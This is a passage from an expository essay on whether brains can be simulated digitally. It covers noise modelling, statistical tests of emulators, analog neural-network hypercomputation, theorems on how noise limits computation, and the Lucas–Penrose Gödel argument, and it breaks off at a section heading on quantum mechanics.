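
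Suppose E is −65 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, σ is 1 (in millivolts per square root of a millisecond), and the step is 0.1 milliseconds. If the voltage is −60 millivolts, the pull towards rest lowers it by 0.025 millivolts. The noise term is 0.316 times z, so a draw of 0.8 raises the voltage by 0.253 millivolts. The new voltage is about −59.77 millivolts. If the voltage passes the neuron's threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage.

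The square root is there because independent random kicks partly cancel. Cutting the time step to a quarter gives four times as many kicks, and each must be half as large for the total spread to stay the same. If a programmer multiplied the noise by Δt instead, its total effect would shrink toward zero as the steps became finer.

With these numbers, the voltage fluctuates around its resting value with a standard deviation of about 3.2 millivolts, within the range London and colleagues calculated for the cortex. Because the Euler–Maruyama method is approximate, the simulated variance is 0.25% too large, but halving the time step halves this error.

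### Why a perfect copy often disagrees with the original

A simulation of a random brain can be perfect even if its choices differ from the brain's. If a brain picks option A with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3, a perfect simulation has the same probabilities but makes its own random draws. Both pick A on 0.7² = 49% of trials and both pick B on 0.3² = 9%, so they agree on 58%. If someone could return the brain to its starting state and run it again, the second run would also agree with the first 58% of the time. In either case, the chance of agreeing on ten such choices in a row is about 0.4%.

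Agreement can also overrate a bad model. A crude program that always picks A matches the brain's choice on 70% of trials, more often than the perfect copy does. A modeller who chose between the two by counting matches would keep the crude program, which has none of the brain's variability.

This problem arises in Mitelut's *A theory of neural emulators* (2024), which proposes training machine-learning models on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour until they act just as the animal does. The models are meant to learn the joint probability of activity and behaviour, which is the right target. But Mitelut defines an emulator's capacity as the accuracy of its predictions, for example on data held back from training. If accuracy means predicting the outcome that occurs, no emulator of the brain above can exceed 70% on average, and the one that reaches 70% has the wrong probabilities.

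It is better to score the probabilities themselves. Under the logarithmic score, a model earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually happened. A model that gives option A a probability of q earns, on average,

0.7 · ln(q) + 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

The average score is highest, at −0.61, when q is 0.7. It falls to −0.76 when q is 0.9, and a model that treats A as certain scores minus infinity the first time the brain picks B.

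### Testing whether two distributions match

Nobody can observe a probability directly, so a tester has to count outcomes over many trials. Suppose the simulation picks A with probability 0.65 instead of 0.70. By the usual convention, the tester accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials needed on each side is roughly

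n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.70 · 0.30 + 0.65 · 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small differences take many trials to detect. Telling 0.70 from 0.69, for example, takes about 33,000 trials on each side.

A computer can restart the simulation from the same state as often as the tester likes, so the tester can estimate the simulation's probability precisely. About 700 trials of the brain are then enough. But the woman who chooses between coffee and tea makes one choice each morning, so 700 trials would take almost two years. Asking her more often would not help much, because she is in a different state after drinking a coffee than when she has just woken up.

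A living brain cannot be reset between trials, and it tires, remembers its earlier answers and learns. If the woman's probability of ordering coffee rose steadily from 0.6 to 0.8 over the two years, a simulation with a constant probability of 0.7 would produce a similar total but use the wrong probability on most mornings.

A small enough test almost never finds a difference, so finding none does not prove that the distributions are the same. The tester can instead decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable and check whether the data rule out anything larger. With 1,370 trials on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. To rule out a difference of five points, the two measured percentages must be within about 1.5 points of each other.

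All this applies to one choice in one situation. Twenty two-way choices in a row can produce 1,048,576 different sequences, and no experiment could measure the probability of each. Researchers therefore compare summaries, such as averages, variances and how often a choice is immediately repeated. They can also train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to distinguish brain recordings from the simulation's output. If the classifier does no better than guessing on new examples, it has found no difference, although, like Turing's interrogator, it may have missed one.

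Researchers have to judge the simulation against the brain's own variation from trial to trial. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes on average after a certain stimulus, and one run of the simulation produces twelve. Twelve is outside the neuron's range if its count always falls between nine and eleven, but unremarkable if the count varies from four to eighteen. Researchers can split the brain's trials into two random halves, measure how much the halves differ, and see whether the simulation differs from the brain by more than that. They also have to check that the simulation varies enough. A model that fired exactly ten spikes every time would be closer to a typical trial than a perfect copy would be, but it would not vary as the neuron does.

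Variation between trials can be too loose a standard for judging a simulation, because it includes the effects of differences in the input, such as the whisker movements in the mouse experiment by Hires and colleagues. If nobody has recorded those differences, a poor simulation could pass the test.

### Randomness adds no computable functions

Unlike a deterministic machine, a machine with real dice can produce an outcome that nothing determined in advance. But in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a machine with dice can compute only what a deterministic machine can, provided its probabilities are computable. Phillips's *Computability and Probabilistic machines* sets out their definitions and results in a series of slides.

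In the proof, a machine reads an endless tape of 0s and 1s from a random device and prints symbols. Each digit is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. A deterministic machine is one whose tape contains only 1s. Because a random machine may print different symbols on different runs, the proof needs a definition of the set of symbols that the machine can be relied on to print. One definition is the set of all symbols that the machine will eventually print with probability above one half. Another, seemingly stricter, requires a non-zero chance that the machine prints exactly the set in question. Both definitions allow the same sets. If p is computable, meaning that a program can produce its digits one after another, deterministic machines can print all of those sets too.

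The result covers functions because a function is a set of input-output pairs. If a machine prints all the pairs, anyone can find the output for a given input by waiting for its pair to appear.

Under the first definition, the deterministic machine tries every tape that the random device could have produced. Three tosses of a fair coin give eight possible tapes, each with probability 1/8. If the random machine prints 7 on five of these tapes, its chance of printing 7 is at least 5/8, which is above one half, so the deterministic machine prints 7. It then goes on to the sixteen tapes of four tosses, the thirty-two tapes of five, and so on. It eventually prints every symbol with a probability above one half, and no others. If the coin is biased, the machine weights each tape by its probability, which it can calculate because p is computable. The argument fails for a non-computable p.

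A machine that copies an endless series of fair coin tosses will almost certainly print a non-computable series, which no deterministic machine could print. Phillips ends by objecting that the theorem therefore seems to be nonsense. But the machine meets neither definition, because its chance of printing any particular series is zero, as Phillips notes for a machine of this type. Nobody could pick a non-computable function and use such a machine to find its values.

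The theorem does not cover speed. A hundred tosses have more than 10³⁰ possible tapes, too many to try. A brain simulation doesn't have to try them all, because it only has to produce one typical run at a time, which requires a supply of random numbers.

### Pseudo-random numbers and physical noise

One very small pseudo-random number generator multiplies the last number by five, adds three, and keeps the remainder after dividing by sixteen. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, and dividing each number by sixteen gives values between 0 and 1. The series looks haphazard at first, but even and odd numbers alternate, and it repeats after sixteen steps. The generators that scientists use have far more internal states and scramble their output more thoroughly.

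Turing remarked that you can't normally tell by observing a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine can produce a similar effect by basing its choices on the digits of π. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its reply to a new number from its earlier replies. He didn't prove that this was impossible, but modern cryptography depends on programs of this kind.

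A poor generator can distort a simulation's results. In 1992 the physicists Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong reported that a generator with a good reputation gave systematically wrong results in a simulation of a magnet. They could detect the error because the exact answer was known. Brain modellers have no exact answer to check against, but they can repeat a simulation with a different type of generator and see whether the statistics agree.

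A generator can also start repeating its numbers during a long simulation. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If each needed one random number per second, a generator that repeats after 2⁶⁴ numbers would start again after about two days. Popular generators have much longer cycles, and one repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 numbers. A more likely mistake is to start the generators for different parts of the brain from the same number, which would give identical noise to neurons that are supposed to be independent.

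There is strong reason to expect no visible difference between a brain simulated with physical randomness and one simulated with a generator good enough for cryptography. If the simulated brain did noticeably better at some task with physical randomness, the simulation and the task would together form a test that distinguishes the generator's output from true randomness. Cryptographers have searched hard for a practical test like this and would consider the generator broken if they found one. Nobody has proved that no such test exists, but it would be strange if the brain happened to contain one.

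However, someone who knows the program and its starting number could predict every draw, and could beat the simulated brain at rock-paper-scissors whenever its choices depended on those draws. Taking the random numbers from a physical source prevents this. Many computer chips already contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random digits, so a critic who insists on real randomness can easily have it. But then nobody can repeat a run unless the computer saves every digit. Pseudo-random numbers are repeatable, so Nolte and colleagues could give two runs of their simulated cortex the same noise and change a single spike.

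### Heninger's objection

Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated chaos in the brain for AI Impacts, doubts that random numbers are enough to simulate a brain, and writes in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* (2023) that whole brain emulation seems impossible on a classical computer. Engineers design chips so that microscopic randomness can't disturb a bit. Neurons have complicated internal dynamics, and Heninger thinks no level of organisation in the brain stops microscopic fluctuations from growing until they affect behaviour. He thinks a complicated deterministic system with a simple random number generator attached is a poor model of a complicated indeterministic system such as a human being.

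Heninger states the claim about levels more firmly than the mixed evidence in the AI Impacts review supports. But the objection is still reasonable without that claim, because noise in the brain may have a structure that simple random numbers lack.

The objection holds for a model that computes an answer deterministically and then adds noise. But in the synapse and membrane simulations above, every random draw changes the state, and the state determines the probabilities for later draws. The random number generator can be simple because the simulation's rules supply the structure. Whether this is enough depends on the kind of noise.

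Noise in different neurons may be correlated, for example because they share inputs. If 10,000 neurons have independent noise, their average fluctuates only 1% as much as a single neuron. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the average fluctuates 32% as much, and adding more neurons hardly reduces it. A simulation that left out the correlation would make the brain's averages far too steady. A program can include it by giving each neuron a mixture of a shared draw c and a private draw z:

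noise = √0.1 · c + √0.9 · z

Noise can also persist over time, as with the worn wheel in the analyser. To simulate this, the program stores the noise's current value and changes it a little at each step. Modellers need simultaneous recordings from many neurons to measure correlations between them, and long recordings to measure persistence.

The strength of the noise may depend on the state of the brain. Suppose a synapse releases for 2% of spikes when an animal is drowsy and 18% when it is alert, and the animal spends half its time in each state. The average is 10%. A connection made of five such synapses transmits about 10% of spikes in the drowsy state and 63% in the alert state. A model that used the average would predict 41% in both. A program can easily fix this by checking the state before it looks up the probability. Measuring the probability in every relevant state is harder, because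 ten conditions that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations.

Random events can also have lasting effects on a brain by changing what it learns. The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process of this kind. An urn contains one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Synapses that strengthen when they succeed in transmitting a signal might behave similarly, with a few lucky releases early on leading to a strong connection.

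A program can simulate Pólya's urn perfectly by making each draw change the odds of the next. Over many runs it will produce the right spread of outcomes, but copying a particular urn that ended up 80% red requires counting its balls. In the same way, copying a particular person would require measuring her synapses as they are now, because the rules of learning and the statistics of the noise would only generate someone she might have become. AGI doesn't have to match a particular person, so any outcome that learns well enough would do.

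Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, develop a more technical version of the worry. They accept that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems and generate typical examples of their behavior. They argue that this fails when chaos is non-stationary, meaning its statistics change unpredictably, or multistable, meaning the system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts. In those cases, they say, even a typical example is impossible to emulate.

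That conclusion is too strong when the rules of change are known. If a release probability drifts because a chemical concentration drifts, a program can simulate the concentration too and generate a typical history of both. For a multistable system, the program can choose a starting state at random with the right probabilities, or use a measured starting state to copy a particular individual. Heninger and Johnson's case is stronger when the model leaves out whatever drives the change. They argue that if a neuron is chaotic in these ways, no model with a few variables will be good enough, and the modeller may have to simulate the neuron's proteins or even its atoms.

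A simplified model can also give the wrong probabilities, in which case even perfect random numbers will not help. In a quantum system, each extra particle adds three dimensions to the equation that a computer has to solve, so physicists who study many particles have to approximate heavily. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Impacts blog, almost any approximation might make all the accessible states equally likely, even where the real system favours some of them. This is a conjecture, and it matters only if the brain relies on quantum states that such approximations would destroy.

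A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argues that intelligence cannot depend on chaos in any way that a random number generator could not replace. People have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica, and the commenter says something systematic must explain this, such as learning algorithms that pick up regularities in the world. Chaos can't be the explanation, on this view, because it has no predictable useful effects beyond those of random numbers. The argument is persuasive about AGI, but it applies to the noise in a network, not to everything a chaotic network does. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, the connections that amplified noise at rest also helped spread a reliable response to touch. That response would survive if random numbers replaced the random release of neurotransmitter at each synapse, but not if they replaced the whole network.

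## Continuous quantities, and whether noise adds or removes computing power

A random number generator can stand in for noise, but some critics still doubt digital simulation because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. The voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary continuously. The exact value of such a quantity might need infinitely many digits, and those digits might hold information that no program could produce.

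A single number can encode which computer programs eventually stop. If all possible programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the nth digit after the decimal point can be 5 if program n eventually stops and 1 if it runs for ever. This is a definite number between 0.11 and 0.56, but no Turing machine can print all its digits, because that machine would solve the halting problem. A brain that contained a voltage of exactly this value, and could read it digit by digit, would be capable of hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can.

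### A table inside one weight

The strongest formal version of this idea comes from Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*. Their network has a fixed, finite number of simplified neurons. Each holds a value between 0 and 1, and at every tick of a clock they all update by the rule

xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) + bᵢ · u(t) + cᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of neuron i, u is the input, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 as they are, and turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.

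The network's computing power depends on its weights. With whole-number weights, it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states and no other memory. With fractions as weights, it can compute anything a Turing machine can, because the digits of a neuron's value serve as the tape. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) notes that even this requires unlimited precision, since the number of digits may grow during the computation. With arbitrary real numbers as weights, the network can compute things that no Turing machine can.

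Suppose that one weight, w, is the number described above, and that it begins 0.5115. Two operations of the permitted kind read its first digit and then remove it:

answer = σ(10w − 2)

new w = σ(10w − 1 − 4 · answer)

At first 10w − 2 is about 3.1, which σ cuts to 1, meaning that program 1 stops. The new w begins 0.115. Now 10w − 2 is about −0.85, which σ raises to 0, meaning that program 2 runs forever. Each repetition gives one more answer. Because the only digits are 1 and 5, 10w never falls between 1.6 and 5.1, so the neurons never have to distinguish nearly equal numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag used the same method, with a base-9 weight containing only even digits.

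A table with one entry per question takes a long time to search because the number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the question. There are about a million questions of twenty binary digits and more than 10³⁰ of a hundred. If its running time can grow exponentially too, a network with the right weight can answer every yes-or-no problem, computable or not. To make the network faster, Siegelmann and Sontag stored circuits in the weight, one for each length of question. The network counts the question's digits, shifts the weight until it reaches the right circuit, and simulates it. Fewer than a thousand neurons are enough, and only one weight has to be irrational.

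In polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, these networks can solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly. This class contains the problems that circuits of polynomially growing size can solve, even if no program could design the circuits. It includes a version of the halting problem in which a row of n marks stands for the nth program.

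### Where the extra power comes from

To tell whether a program stops, the network in the example looks up the answer in a weight that already contains it, instead of working it out. *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) made this precise by showing that a network's power depends on the information content of its weights. The logician Martin Davis objected to this kind of hypercomputation because it is unsurprising that a machine given something non-computable can produce something non-computable.

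So a brain needs more than continuous quantities to compute a particular non-computable function. A number picked at random has zero chance of encoding that function, as does an endless series of coin tosses. Evolution or learning would have had to set the weight to the right value, and nobody has suggested how they could find it.

Siegelmann and Sontag compared their weights to physical constants such as friction and electrical resistance, which affect how a system behaves even if nobody can measure them exactly. They accepted that a system with rational constants would behave the same way over any limited time. They also proved that in a run of T steps, the number of binary digits of the weights that can affect the output is at most proportional to T. A digital computer that had those digits could therefore match the network for any fixed period, though a longer period would require more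 digits.

A run of a thousand steps might thus depend on about a thousand binary digits, or 300 decimal digits. But a neuron's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts and fluctuates by about 3, so only about 33 levels can be distinguished, which is equivalent to about five binary digits. A concentration is a whole number of molecules divided by a volume, so it is not continuous.

Siegelmann and Sontag claimed only a weak kind of robustness for their networks, in which errors do no harm if they are small enough for the length of the run. In the example, an error of 0.001 in w becomes ten times larger with each shift, and by the fourth answer it is larger than the digits.

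### Noise and finite memory

Even very small noise removes the extra power of such networks, according to Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (full version 1998). They prove that a noisy analogue system can compute no more than a finite automaton if it runs in separate time steps, its state stays within a bounded region, and the noise spreads that state over a continuous range of values at each step. The proof also assumes that the system gives the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

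This is roughly because noise makes nearby states impossible to tell apart, so a bounded region can hold only a limited number of distinguishable states. Digits too fine to be distinguished from the noise can't store anything.

A finite automaton can be as powerful as a laptop, which is one itself because its memory is limited. A person or a laptop could escape that limit only with an endless supply of paper or disks. Maass and Orponen also showed that if the noise stays within a small enough bound, the system can still do everything that finite automata can do. The theorem supports the simulation argument because a brain that meets its conditions can't solve any problem that is out of reach for a digital computer with enough memory.

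Noise with no such bound reduces a network's computing power more. Bell-curve noise is of this type, since very large disturbances are rare but possible. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a network with such noise in every neuron can't even tell reliably whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s began with a 0. For long strings, its answer can depend only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r. This holds for any choice of weights and noise strength.

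In the proof, the noise gives the system some chance c, at every step, of landing in a state that has nothing to do with the previous one. The influence of an old input therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − c per step. If the network has to be right with probability ½ + ε, it has effectively forgotten the input once

(1 − c)ʳ < 2ε

For a network that has to be right 90% of the time, ε is 0.4. If c is 1%, the memory lasts at most 23 steps. If c is one in a trillion and each step takes a millisecond, the limit is about seven years. Noise in a brain would have to scramble every relevant neuron at once to erase all trace of the past, so c would be far smaller still. The theorem is therefore compatible with people remembering their childhood. It also applies to laptops, if one counts the thermal noise in their circuits. Laptops work because that noise is very unlikely to be large enough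 to flip a bit.

Maass and Sontag also showed that a designer can make any circuit without feedback loops as reliable as desired without adding neurons. Multiplying all the circuit's weights by a large enough number makes the signals much stronger than the noise.

*On probabilistic analog automata* later extended the limit to what it calls "any reasonable" probabilistic automata. These theorems cover systems that run in discrete steps, which brains don't. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reported no major breakthroughs on noise in continuous time, although it cites one result showing that circuits with feedback also have the power of finite automata under bounded noise.

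### Noise and long-run statistics

A program can simulate many systems for any fixed period without being able to compute what they do in the long run. Even for some systems with one variable and a computable rule, no program can compute long-run statistics such as the share of time the system spends in each region. The usual proof builds a Turing machine into the system's fine detail, so that the statistics depend on whether the machine stops.

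Noise seems to destroy such constructions. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied systems that jump from one state to the next by a computable rule, within a bounded region of a space with finitely many dimensions. After each jump, noise moves the state to a random point within a distance ε. They proved three theorems:

- For almost every ε above zero, the long-run statistics are computable.
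- If there is only one long-run distribution, whatever the starting state, and a program can compute the rule in polynomial time, then the time needed to compute the distribution is polynomial in 1/α, where α is the acceptable error. Each extra decimal digit multiplies the work by a fixed factor.
- If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule meets a further condition on how easily a program can integrate it, then precision beyond the level of the noise is cheap. The work grows only as a power of the number of digits.

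The time limits leave out constants that depend on the system and the noise. These could be astronomically large for a system with as many variables as a brain, so we can infer little from the theorems about what is practical. A brain also learns, ages and dies, so it may never settle into long-run statistics. The results are still evidence against the idea that noise is a source of non-computability. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise always removes non-computable behaviour from systems with finitely many dimensions. They also suggest that memory determines the computing power of a noisy system, where a system with M bits of memory has about 2ᴹ states that remain distinguishable despite the noise.

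*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) summarises the first theorem as "the presence of noise forbids uncomputability". This summary is too general, because the theorem requires the probabilities of the noise to be computable.

### Coins with non-computable odds

The 1956 theorem on machines with dice has the same condition. *Stochastic Analog Networks and Computational Complexity* (Siegelmann, 1999) examines networks with rational weights that can flip coins with a fixed probability p of landing heads. If p is rational, the networks can compute only computable functions. Without the condition, when p can be any real number, they can compute some non-computable functions in polynomial time, though fewer than networks with real-valued weights can.

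The network estimates p by tossing the coin many times and calculating the share of heads. The digits of p encode useful answers, as those of w did. The network also needs fair random choices, which it makes by tossing the biased coin twice. Heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, so these two results can stand for 0 and 1, and the network ignores the others.

Counting how often a random event happens is a very slow way to measure its probability. The typical error after n tosses is at most 0.5/√n, so each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many tosses. At one toss per millisecond, measuring a synapse's release probability to six digits would take about 32 years, and a seventh digit would take over 3,000. Even if all 10¹⁴ synapses in a brain had exactly the same probability, and something counted their releases every millisecond for eighty years, the result would be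 accurate to between thirteen and fourteen digits, enough to store about 45 yes-or-no answers.

The probability would also have to stay constant to that many digits, but real release probabilities keep changing. Siegelmann's networks also need perfectly reliable neurons beside the random ones, whereas every neuron in a brain is noisy. She points out that if every neuron fails at a constant rate, the network can't compute any function that takes longer and longer to compute as its input grows.

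No experiment could show that a probability is non-computable, because there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to it. For the same reason, a simulation loses almost no accuracy by using one of those numbers instead. Siegelmann proved that the number of binary digits that matter in a run of T steps is proportional to the logarithm of T. If a program rounded each release probability to within 10⁻²⁶, and a simulated synapse and the real one drew the same random number, they would disagree only when that number fell between the two probabilities. With one draw per second for each of 10¹⁴ synapses over eighty years, the chance of any disagreement is about one in 400.

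### Non-computable waves

Hypercomputing networks must start with a non-computable number. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards seemed to show that ordinary physics could produce one. They studied the equation for waves in three dimensions, such as sound, and described a starting wave whose height a program can compute to any accuracy at every point, but whose height at one particular place and later time is a non-computable number.

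The construction uses focusing. Take a wave that starts at rest and whose height f depends only on the distance from a centre. If it travels one unit of distance per unit of time, its height at the centre at time 1 is

f(1) + f′(1)

where f′ is the slope. The height at the centre therefore depends on how steep the starting wave was at distance 1, and a ripple can be steep while being extremely low.

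One can now add a ripple for every program that stops. If program n stops after k steps, its ripple has a slope of 1/2ⁿ at distance 1 and a height of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Running the first fifty programs for fifty steps is enough to calculate the starting height to within 1/2⁵⁰, because all the other ripples together are lower than that. But program 3 might stop after a trillion steps. Its ripple would be too low to affect this calculation, yet it would add 1/8 to the height at the centre. The binary digits of the total slope at distance 1 show which programs stop, so no Turing machine can compute the height at the centre.

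Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that this depends on how one measures the closeness of two waves. If only heights count, two waves can start arbitrarily close and later differ by 1/8 at the centre. If slopes count as well, waves that start close stay close, and Weihrauch and Zhong proved that a program can compute the later wave from a description of the starting wave that includes its slopes. No program can supply such a description for the wave of Pour-El and Richards, because its slope is non-computable from the start, and the equation only turns that non-computable slope into a non-computable height.

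Including the slopes also makes physical sense because a wave's energy depends on them. And the example would require someone to prepare arbitrarily fine ripples in a medium made of atoms.

The standard equations for neurons do not have this problem. Voltage spreads along a nerve fibre by a kind of diffusion, which smooths out small ripples. Ion channels can amplify a difference in voltage, but only by a limited factor over a fixed time, so a program that starts with enough digits can track the voltage.

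### Rounding errors smaller than the noise

A practical simulation rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, and in a chaotic system even a tiny rounding error soon changes the trajectory. Noise makes these errors much less harmful. In the membrane simulation described earlier, each step adds a random kick with a standard deviation of 0.316 millivolts. If rounding then shifts the voltage by 10⁻¹⁴ millivolts, the unrounded model would have reached the same voltage with a very slightly different kick. Chaos amplifies the shift, but the unrounded model could have followed the resulting trajectory with almost the same probability.

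A standard inequality from information theory limits the total effect. If each update has a rounding error of at most δ and bell-curve noise of standard deviation s, then after N updates the probability of any pattern of spikes changes by at most

D = (√N / 2) · (δ / s)

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, which makes δ roughly 10⁻¹⁴ millivolts here. Simulating a hundred billion such neurons for eighty years, with 10,000 updates per second for each, takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ updates. D is then about 0.025. If the unrounded model would order coffee on a given morning with probability 70%, the rounded one would do so with probability between 67.5% and 72.5%, even after eighty years.

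Because of the √N in the formula, an error can do damage even if it is smaller than the noise. Suppose rounding raises every neuron's voltage by a tenth of the noise. Averaging 10,000 neurons with independent noise makes the noise a hundred times smaller but leaves the error unchanged, so the error is now ten times the noise. It would affect anything in the brain that responds to the average.

The formula also covers only rounding, and gives no protection against wrong equations or signals mistaken for noise.

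Finally, it assumes noise in every quantity that the program rounds, but some quantities in a brain may have very little. Suppose a program stores the strength of a synapse to three decimal places, and each successful spike should increase it by 0.0004. Starting from 1, the program calculates 1.0004, rounds it to 1.000, and repeats this at every spike. After a thousand spikes the strength should be 1.4, but the stored value is still 1.000. The programmer can fix this by storing more digits, or by having the program round up at random 40% of the time.

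## Gödel's theorem and quantum physics as grounds for a non-computable brain

The arguments for hypercomputation described above start from physical quantities. Roger Penrose instead starts from what mathematicians can do. He argues from this that the brain must contain a non-computable process, and then looks for physics that could provide it.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check any proof. A program can therefore list all the system's theorems by checking every possible string of symbols in turn to see whether it is a proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then there is a true statement about whole numbers that it cannot prove.

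Gödel's theorem is easiest to see with programs that may or may not stop. Given a formal system F, we can write a program P that searches F's proofs for a proof that P itself never stops. If P finds one, it stops. If F contains such a proof, P will eventually find it and stop. F can then also prove that P stops, by working through P's steps, so F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof that P never stops, and P searches forever. "P never stops" is then a true statement that F can't prove. Logicians call such a statement a Gödel sentence of F, and Gödel showed how to write it as a statement of arithmetic.

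### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem refutes the view that minds are machines. Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. In outline it runs:

1. Suppose a program could print every mathematical statement that a human mathematician could ever establish. These statements are then the theorems of a formal system, F.
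2. F is consistent and includes arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. So no program could do everything she does.

According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians do not find such arguments fully convincing, but they disagree about what is wrong with them.

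The fourth step claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument. To establish the sentence itself, which F cannot prove, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This seems easy for ordinary arithmetic, but F is supposed to contain everything she could ever establish, including her most speculative ideas about infinite sets. Experts have been wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

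The second step is also doubtful, because mathematicians make mistakes. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) recounts Turing's suggestion that a machine could escape the consequences of Gödel's theorem by not claiming to be infallible. Penrose answers that individual errors don't matter, because mathematicians can find and correct them. He is interested in what they would accept after careful checking.

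But programs can correct themselves too. A program could attempt the halting problem by first answering "never" for every possible program, then running them all side by side and changing its answer for each one that stops. It changes each answer at most once, so every answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct. Yet no Turing machine can compute the list of final answers, because that would solve the halting problem, and there is no general way to tell when a "never" has become final. A community of mathematicians that eventually corrected all its errors might likewise end up with a body of truths that no program could print as settled results, although an ordinary computer could simulate the mathematicians at every step. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* extends Gödel's theorem to systems that can retract statements, so incompleteness applies to them too.

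### Knowing which system one is

Even a perfectly consistent mathematician could use Gödel's theorem against F only if she knew which system F was. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that she might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose. He was convinced that human thought is superior to machines, but he didn't claim that his theorem alone proved it. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) describes his view that a mind equivalent to a finite machine could not completely understand its own functioning.

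The Gödel argument has to be about an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and memory. If a real mathematician's brain is the machine, its Gödel sentence has to include a description of the brain. Reading one number for each of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, at one per second, would take over three million years. A real mathematician will also establish only finitely many statements in her lifetime, and a program could print those from a list. It is therefore unclear how much the argument shows about real brains.

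According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Penrose's main conclusion is that human mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by a procedure that they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. They might still use a sound procedure that they can't recognise as sound. To exclude that possibility, Penrose argues that all the procedures mathematicians use ought to be knowable, since mathematicians can explain their proofs to one another. He also finds it implausible that natural selection gave people an unfathomable algorithm for advanced mathematics, which was of no use to their ancestors. If people learned the algorithm instead, he thinks they could at least know the rules of learning that produced it.

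It would be hard to tell from the rules of learning whether the result is sound. Engineers know exactly how they train a neural network and can read every number in it, but they can't tell from this whether everything it would ever assert is true. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes the related point that mathematicians don't only give proofs. They also have to choose which assumptions to reason from, and this choice is fallible and follows no precise set of rules. A machine could choose assumptions in the same fallible way without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

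Penrose's second argument does not require knowing which system one is. A mathematician supposes that she is the formal system F. She trusts her own methods, so on this supposition F is sound. Adding the supposition to F gives a system F′, which must then also be sound, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. She reached this conclusion using only her own methods and the supposition, which together make up F′. F′ can therefore prove its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible for a sound system, so she cannot be F.

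Chalmers replied in 1995 that the fault lies in the mathematician's belief that she knows her own methods are sound. Similar reasoning derives a contradiction from that belief alone, whether or not she is a machine. The philosopher Peter Koellner has since examined the logic in detail. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* reports that several critics, including Koellner, think the argument has problems that probably can't be resolved even if mathematicians are sound.

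The replies remove the reason Gödel's theorem seemed to give for thinking the brain is non-computable, though they don't prove that it is computable. People also show no general ability to tell which programs stop. For example, a short program can search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have known of this problem for nearly three centuries and still don't know whether the program would stop.

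### Why ordinary quantum mechanics is not enough

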